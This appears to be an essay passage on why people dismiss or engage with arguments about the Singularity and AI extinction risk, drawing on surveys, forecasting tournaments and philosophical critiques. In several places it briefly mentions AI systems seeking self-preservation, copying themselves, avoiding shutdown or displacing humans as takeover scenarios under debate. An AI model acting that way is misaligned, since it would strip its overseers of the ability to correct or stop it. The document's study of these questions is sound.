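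If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have offered more days. Yudkowsky, who named the problem, explained in *Pascal's Mugging* that it is hard to escape because the probability of a promise may not shrink as fast as the promise grows. A very short description can stand for a very large number. In the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers containing that many threes, so adding one arrow makes the offer vastly larger but hardly any more complicated.

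So the man has a point if he says that "everyone will die" is just what people would say to make him listen. Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, objects to a similar move by longtermists, who think that improving the far future is one of the most important things we can do. When he tells them that their claims about the future lack evidence, some reply that even a 1 percent chance would be enough, given the stakes. But anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. Thorstad's example is a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. We can't give a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand mutually exclusive futures, so 1 percent is a lot, and an advocate needs evidence to justify it. If his argument requires three independent claims to be true and he gives each a 1 percent chance, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

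Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad was criticising, replied that his 1 percent only illustrated how expected value works, and that he found the carols far less credible than the hypothesis he was defending. His reply seems right, but it means he and Thorstad have to argue about the evidence.

The best reply to people who compare AI risk to Pascal's mugging is that most small probabilities are far larger than the mugging's one in 10 quadrillion. Gregory Lewis argues this in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* and suggests one in a million as a very cautious threshold for calling a probability Pascalian. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Pilots still rehearse engine failures, and we admire them for it. If someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that AI will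 kill everyone, that is a thousand times Lewis's threshold. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* similarly argues that people who have learned to think with numbers can cope with one chance in 10,000 but will confuse themselves at one in a billion.

The source of a probability estimate also matters. A reader of Lewis's post suggested that even one in a trillion is respectable if it comes from a good statistical model, such as one of asteroid orbits, whereas a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse for us to assign definite probabilities to very improbable outcomes, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round those probabilities down to zero.

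Nobody has a good statistical model of an intelligence explosion, so the man's estimate of one in a thousand is more or less made up. But if he can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million, he probably can't tell it from one in 50 either. Lewis would let him cut his estimate by orders of magnitude because the idea seems outlandish, as long as he then took the result at face value. The man can ignore a claim if the only reason to consider it is how much is at stake, but he has to look at this one for at least a few minutes to find out whether that's the case.

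### Predictions that failed

A person may also dismiss the claim because similar predictions have failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, made the same year, failed too. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found that people most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts were about as likely as non-experts to predict this, and their forecasts looked no different from those that had already failed.

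People have long predicted the end of the world, and so far they have always been wrong. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Many of the Americans Billet surveyed still expect the world to end in their lifetimes.

This record is a very good reason not to trust the next person who names a date. If forecasters say "twenty years" whatever the truth is, we learn nothing when they say it, just as Alexander learned nothing from finding Velikovsky convincing. But learning nothing leaves our earlier probability unchanged. Simon's mistake shows that the problem was harder than he thought, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will ever solve it.

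The record of failed extinction predictions is also less informative than it looks, because survivors will always find that every such prediction has failed, whether extinction was very unlikely or they were lucky. Our long survival is still decent evidence that natural disasters rarely wipe out a species like ours, but it isn't much evidence about the danger from a machine that nobody has built before.

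*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a LessWrong post, argues from the trend that human progress has continued through many kinds of disasters, and adds that even very good theories have often turned out to be wrong. An ingenious theory of why AI is dangerous may therefore be enough to make the danger worth considering, but it still has a decent chance of failing in some unexpected way. A reader quoted in the discussion of the post thought this was reasonable for a first pass, but that once you have engaged with the arguments, you should either find something in them you actually disagree with or raise your estimate of the risk.

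### Why believers believe

A sceptic may say that people believe in the Singularity because the belief gives them something they want. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the most detailed version of this argument in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), where he compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, a troubled world is about to give way to a perfect one, and people exchange their bodies for better ones that don't die. Geraci also thought that such promises helped AI research gain prestige and money.

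James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, made a similar comparison in a 2008 essay on millennial movements. He warned that people with strong millennial hopes may become fatalistic or too sure that everything will turn out well. But he thought these hopes could also give people the energy to deal with real dangers.

Newport suspects status is involved. He thinks some people had worried about rogue AI for so long that when ChatGPT came out, they couldn't resist concluding that their warnings had been right, which made them, in their own minds, "quite literally the potential saviors of humanity".

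If all of this is true, a believer's word is weaker evidence. Suppose you give a claim a 1 percent chance, and a friend tells you he is convinced of it. If he would say this 90 percent of the time when such a claim is true and 9 percent of the time when it is false, you should move to about 9 percent. If he longs for the claim to be true, and would say this 60 percent of the time even when it is false, you should move to only about 1.5 percent. If he longs for it so strongly that he would be just as likely to say this when it is false as when it is true, you should stay at 1 percent.

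But you wouldn't go below 1 percent, since his wishing for something doesn't make it less likely to happen. Concluding that a claim is false because of why people believe it is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it. If a man selling a house tells you that the roof is sound, you should discount his opinion, but if he shows you the beams, you can inspect them yourself. You might also check whether he has avoided showing you the attic, because people with a motive tend to leave things out. The arguments for the Singularity are partly like the beams, since anyone can look for a flaw in Chalmers's premises. But when an advocate says he just has a feeling that AGI is three years away, you have only his word to go on.

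Motives can also help you decide whether to examine a claim. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander asks when he is entitled to dismiss an idea as absurd, using the example of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He suggests asking why the idea reached you. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea. But the Saudi government was planning to spend $500 billion on the skyscraper, so if the plan is absurd, you need to explain why it would do that. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. He admits this is close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why your opponent is wrong before showing that he is.

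The same question is useful at the dinner table. The man heard the sister-in-law's claim because many people believe it, including some of the scientists who built the field. Hope of immortality might explain Kurzweil's belief, but it doesn't explain the beliefs of people who expect AI to kill them, or of Bengio, who found the conclusion painful. People like him may still be wrong, but wishful thinking is a poor explanation for their belief.

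Believers explain away their critics in the same way. Joep Meindertsma and Ivanov published a conversation about the psychology of AI risk. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, and Ivanov is the psychotherapist who invented characters to illustrate why people dismiss the risk. They attribute much of other people's disbelief to denial. Ivanov's mother, for instance, told him that she wants to believe he is wrong. Meindertsma notices that sceptics give very different arguments, and he regards several of them as ways of coping. But sceptics might also give different arguments because the case has several weak points.

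Both men admit that their own side has unhealthy coping mechanisms and strange beliefs too. Ivanov says he is a somewhat anxious person, which makes him prone to care about dangers, and that he finds AI safety a lot of fun. Someone could easily use those two facts to explain why he believes in the danger, but that explanation would be no more evidence about AI than his mother's wishes are. Likewise, the experiments on smokers and investors who avoid bad news may help explain why someone refuses to listen, but they can't show that he has missed anything true.

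### Sceptics who did the reading

Thorstad has also criticised the Singularity itself, in a paper called *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he considers it an extraordinary claim that AI could become many times more intelligent than any human within months or years, and doesn't think its defenders have produced extraordinary evidence. He gives several reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow so fast:

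- New ideas get harder to find, as Becker also argued.
- AI depends on many components, and one that is hard to improve could hold back the rest.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how long any trend can last.
- Better hardware brings much smaller gains in what computers can do. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware have produced only steady, linear gains.

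Thorstad then examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports his thesis that design ability is proportional to intelligence by noting that Alan Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design hardly anything of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis holds at some levels of intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion needs it to keep holding as intelligence increases. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but didn't design a computer. Bostrom had argued that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so cleverer designers should speed up progress. Thorstad answers that the effort had grown enormously.

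One reader replied that growth can accelerate even if ideas get much harder to find, citing a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. This works if AI can do most kinds of work and we can turn economic output into more AI workers. Suppose each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the last. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes three times as long. But if each doubling also lets us run four times as many AI researchers, the next one takes only three quarters as long. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next two take 7.5 and 5.6 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years, though physical limits would stop the process before then. If we can run only twice as many researchers after each doubling, each one takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down.

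A commenter defending the paper answered that Thorstad never treats diminishing returns as decisive. Thorstad lists them as one reason for doubt, then asks for an argument strong enough to outweigh all the reasons together. The commenter also said that economic growth is a separate subject from machine intelligence. That is only partly convincing, since the number of AI researchers an economy can afford affects how fast AI improves. But the reader's reply shows only that an explosion is compatible with diminishing returns, and Thorstad could accept that and still think an explosion is unlikely.

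In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doesn't believe that technology has been accelerating. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made far less difference.

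Nordmann also objects to people who extend a curve without asking what could stop it. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40. Some enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 this would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that they had ignored how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit. He was right about the date, but the enthusiasts weren't as foolish as he made them sound. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of conversation.

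Nordmann argues that such claims meet so little resistance because researchers from different fields increasingly have to work together, and each must take the others' word for what their field can do. They would be sceptical of an extraordinary claim in their own discipline, but they badly want to believe that the whole project will work.

One of Nordmann's readers started a list to prove Nordmann right, but changed his mind after filling it with everything from cash machines to MRI scanners. The same reader noticed a larger gap. Nordmann considers and rejects Kurzweil's curves, but he hardly discusses Good's mechanism, in which AI improves itself.

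The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read Kurzweil's 2005 book and explained in *The Singularity Is Far* why he wasn't going to spend his life worrying about the Singularity. He agreed with more of the book than most critics do. He would get rid of death if he could, and he thought nothing in the laws of physics ruled out the Singularity.

But he had learned from his own field to set aside a question like "How can we build a human-level AI?" and look for an easier one that had to be answered first. He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. When he programmed robots to play football, for example, he learned a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, which now looks much less plausible. Yudkowsky told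 him at the time that he was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off.

Aaronson had a better argument about superintelligence. He doubted that future machines would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold, it can simulate any other computer, however slowly, and he suspected that minds might be similar. If so, we could follow whatever a superintelligence did, but only extremely slowly. This is an objection to the most dramatic version of AI++, but it may not be very reassuring, because a mind that ran ten thousand times faster than ours would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

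Aaronson also had a reason for leaving the subject alone that doesn't depend on how likely the Singularity is. Some smart people were already thinking about it, as others were thinking about asteroids, and they were saying what was worth saying. The rest of us had less need to, and he could do more good by working on quantum computing. This reasoning only works if enough people don't follow it, and if everyone else occasionally looks at what those who do study the subject have found. The man at dinner could use the same reason, but he would need to know who is thinking about the Singularity and roughly what they have concluded, which he could probably find out in fifteen minutes.

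## What happens when people do examine the arguments

If people disbelieve in the Singularity mainly because they have never examined the case for it, we should expect many of them to change their minds after examining it.

If dismissal explains most disbelief in the Singularity, most disbelievers should accept the argument after a fair hearing. Suppose 90 out of 100 disbelievers have never considered it. If 60 of the 90 would accept it, dismissal explains most of the disbelief. If only 10 would, dismissal is just as common but explains very little, because the other 80 would still disbelieve after hearing the argument. Counting the people who dismiss the argument doesn't show which case is real, so someone has to show people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Researchers who have tried this mostly asked about a catastrophe caused by AI. A person can doubt that and still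 expect an intelligence explosion, so this research has tested only part of the prediction.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13 minutes.

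Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how 89 members of the audience answered the same questions before and after. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. People who had heard less about the subject moved further:

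| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as predicted. But before the talk they gave roughly the same estimates as everyone else. If ignorance of the arguments had been keeping their estimates down, they should have started lower. The audience probably contained hardly any dismissers, since someone who thinks the idea is silly won't spend an evening hearing about it. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent in an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates.

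The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, after about an hour. Nobody repeated the evening with a sceptical speaker, so we don't know whether the newcomers would have moved just as far the other way. The survey, written by the speaker and the moderator, came straight after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to conclude anything from.

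### Are the least worried experts the least informed?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether people who build AI already know the arguments. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 experts replied, about 10 percent. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

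One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI would seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal, because they help with almost any goal. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

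The experts who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. As predicted, knowing about instrumental convergence was negatively correlated with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

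Scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity with AI safety research, since people who are worried about AI have a reason to read it that people who regard AI as just another tool don't. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but his survey would look much the same if the causation were reversed.

The safety researchers alone could account for most of the correlation. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, or ten people at most, and most came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also supported Field's project. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. The sizes of the familiarity gap and the spread in ratings are guesses here, but if the safety researchers rated their familiarity 2.3 points above everyone else, ratings across the whole sample had a standard deviation of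 1.4, and familiarity made no difference among the other respondents, the correlation would still be about −0.20.

Knowing a term is also only a rough measure of knowing an argument. In the same survey, 43 percent of these experts had at most heard of the term "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, though many of them probably use it every week. Likewise, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know what "instrumental convergence" meant.

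### Five minutes of reading, or a conversation

Field's survey also included an experiment in which each expert read one of four short passages, assigned at random, so the results don't depend on who chose to read what. One passage was by Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, and another was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

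Afterwards the experts were slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews. The experiment may also have been too small to show an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so it could easily have missed a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. And few people would revise their view of the future of their own field after five minutes of reading.

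Some readers had clearly thought about what they read. One complained that the passage extrapolated improvements in the same way as Kurzweil, who assumed that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Another wrote that if trends could predict the future, he would be a very rich investor. Whether or not their objections were sound, both readers were responding to the argument, and neither was persuaded by it.

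Conversation may have more effect than a printed passage, since an interviewer can answer a person's particular objections. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected at random from people who had submitted papers to two large conferences. Gates set out the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the researchers to respond. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was weak evidence that a lasting effect was more likely among people who were new to the subject. Newcomers also changed their views most at Harvard, but nobody checked later whether the change had lasted.

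A "lasting effect" doesn't have to mean more concern, though. A researcher who had never thought about the subject and came away with a clear reason for rejecting it could also have said yes. Some researchers may have said yes to be kind to an interviewer who had taken an interest in their opinions.

Field notes that Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred material that was more technical, less philosophical, and written by other machine learning researchers. The passage Field's own respondents liked best was by Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI. If experts judge an argument partly by who makes it, they could reject a good one because it came from a philosopher.

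### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of those concerns. They spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed so strongly, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

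They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world has fewer than a million people or produces less than a trillion dollars a year. The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. These are the medians for each group:

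| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

After 80 hours, the typical sceptic's estimate of AI risk had changed by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group's estimates changed more, but not necessarily because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

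The institute had found the same thing in a larger tournament in 2022, where the superforecasters weren't chosen for their doubts about AI. Participants discussed several threats to humanity for four months and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. The 2023 project addressed this problem by concentrating on AI, but the result was the same.

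People who agree to argue with an opponent don't usually convert. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34 percent reported some change in belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Even so, the sceptics' 80 hours are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people disbelieve in AI catastrophe mostly because they haven't looked at the arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group has the harder case to make. The sceptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while the other side has to explain why the future will be different, which takes more steps. Another reader agreed that this probably explains why the argument is long, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually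 wrong. He thought this one probably wasn't good enough if it couldn't persuade smart people with good track records who would lose little by admitting they were wrong.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best of these "cruxes" was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade the sceptics, but a demonstration would have made them more concerned. The concerned group would have been somewhat reassured if years went by without one.

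Even this question wouldn't bring the two sides together. For a typical pair with one person from each group, knowing the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Rosenberg and colleagues show how little a good question can do with the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 percent. She thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, she will go up to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 0.41 percent. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two:

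0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1

At least half the people in each group had a question that was roughly this informative or more so. Yet even if the sceptic in the example gets the answer she least expects, she still thinks there is only about a 3 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

The questions that mattered most to one group often didn't matter much to the other. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human intentions would turn out, and the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects and many of the debated advances in AI's abilities would have changed few minds on either side. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds, perhaps because they trusted those peers to have noticed something.

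The two groups' views were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90 percent, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperformed people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. That is close to what Chalmers meant by "AI", so these sceptics accepted his first premise with more confidence than he had in 2010. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

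We don't know exactly which of Chalmers's other premises the sceptics rejected. They may have expected k, the return on each round of improvement, to be small, or expected people to keep control of superintelligent machines for centuries. Some pointed out that AI would need physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would remain that only humans could do.

The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40. But this question covered a much longer time than the earlier one, and it also counted outcomes short of existential catastrophe, such as the death of half of humanity or a severe fall in well-being. We can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer time and how much from the wider range of outcomes.

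Many sceptics thought the danger was unlikely but still took it seriously. One wrote that a 1 percent risk was a high risk. Another thought that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policies.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to each group's starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, and neither comes from an argument about AI that the other side hadn't read.

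### What engaged sceptics argue

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the fullest list of objections. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts more than thirty of them into six classes:

| Class | Examples, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Priorities | It is too far away; progress will be slow enough to prepare |
| Technical | Machines can't improve themselves; we can turn them off |
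| AI safety | Nobody can do useful safety work yet; AI can't be made safe |
| Ethical | A superintelligence would be kind; the smarter beings should win |
| Biased | Safety researchers don't write code; most AI researchers aren't worried |
| Miscellaneous | The problem will solve itself; regulation will prevent it |

Only a few of these objections imply that a Singularity couldn't happen. One is that self-improvement is impossible, which contradicts Good's mechanism. People who say we could turn the machines off may accept that mechanism completely, and people who think the smarter beings should win expect much the same future as those who fear it. The view that AI can't be made safe is close to Yampolskiy's own. He counts it as scepticism because it casts doubt on safety research, though people who hold it may be more worried than anyone.

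Yampolskiy is writing against the sceptics, and this affects how he labels their objections. He classes "most AI researchers aren't worried" as bias, but a person who can't judge the arguments for himself has good reason to ask what researchers think. He also suggests that many sceptics don't know the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments, and that others have careers that depend on AI. This may be true of some, but he doesn't show how many. He himself quotes a counterexample, a 2009 panel of AI researchers, appointed by their professional association, that reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and was sceptical of it overall. The panel seems to have considered the arguments before rejecting them, unless its review was very careless.

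Field's survey gives some idea of how common these objections are. He used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then had his experts rate statements based on the leading ones. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37 percent that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent that we can always turn them off. Those who agreed with one of the last two statements tended to agree with the other, perhaps because both follow from thinking of AI as a tool.

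Some experts who objected to the arguments still took the subject seriously. Forty-three percent said catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, and since the figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the experts must have held both.

A much larger collection of arguments comes from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find the premises at the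 root of each disagreement.

If people disagreed about all kinds of premise equally often, a type that made up 30 percent of the premises would account for 30 percent of the disagreements. The actual shares for existential risk were quite different:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
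| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed about what would happen in the future and why, but rarely about whether human extinction would be bad or what AI could do at the time. They included Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures, such as a personal assistant that blocks manipulative AI the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and that extinction would leave no second chance. The two men differ on how fast AI will improve and on whether people could recover from a failure. Choosing between them requires examining those two questions, and knowing about either man's character does little to answer them.

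For about three quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers left values unstated more often than anything else, so the analysis could have missed some conflicts over values. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, which supports the reconstructions more than the comparisons that followed.

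Koçak and colleagues say they studied the reasons people gave, which may not be the reasons those people believe what they do. A guest who is afraid of death, or whose company would lose money if governments slowed AI down, can give the same argument about gradual progress as a guest with no such motive. The podcast also leaves out the people this reference is mainly about, because someone who laughs and changes the subject gives no argument for a language model to analyze and is unlikely to be invited for a three-hour interview. The study can show what people disagree about once they are arguing, but not how many people dismiss the subject before then.

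### Extinction or jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues blame exponential growth bias and fear of death for the public's lack of interest in extinction, and recommend that campaigners talk about more immediate harms instead. They tested this in October 2025 on 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed people four at a time. Each person picked the message most likely to get them to act, such as by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

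Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A test of this kind can only rank messages against one another. If somebody would sign petitions about both jobs and extinction, but would sign the one about jobs more readily, the extinction message ranks lower. Wording also matters, because each theme had only three messages. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Nobody asked whether the messages about extinction were believable. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as the 57 percent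 who were concerned about jobs in their own five-country survey. People can be worried about something without wanting to write to their representative about it.

The paper goes too far when it suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk. It gives "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message people will actively dismiss. Four months later, the newcomers at Harvard spent an hour on that message, and most of them raised their estimates. They had chosen to come, so their response doesn't show how the public would react, but they had heard only a little about the subject before and didn't dismiss it.

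Advocates who follow the paper's advice may win support for regulating AI without getting anyone to consider the Singularity. A mother who wants chatbots kept away from her son has a good reason to worry about AI, even if she has no opinion on whether AI systems can design better AI systems. If the experiments on news headlines are right, asking her to sign a petition about chatbots doesn't distract her from the risk of extinction. But if she tells a pollster that she is concerned about AI, that doesn't mean she has examined the case for a Singularity.

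Some near-term worries are more relevant to Singularity scenarios than others. Podcast guests who disagreed about AI companions were often arguing about what a real relationship is, which has nothing to do with k. Those who disagreed about jobs were mostly making different forecasts. The optimists said that earlier machines had destroyed jobs and created others, and some pessimists replied that this time machines would be able to do the thinking as well. If those pessimists are right, machines could also take the jobs of the people who design AI.

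The man at dinner could come to examine the arguments by worrying about his daughter's degree. He might read that AI is taking over junior office jobs and decide that she should study something more practical. That would be a sensible response to a forecast for the next few years, and he may never think about the subject again. Or he might ask which jobs would be left when she is 40, and whether AI research would be one of them, which is very nearly the question his sister-in-law raised.
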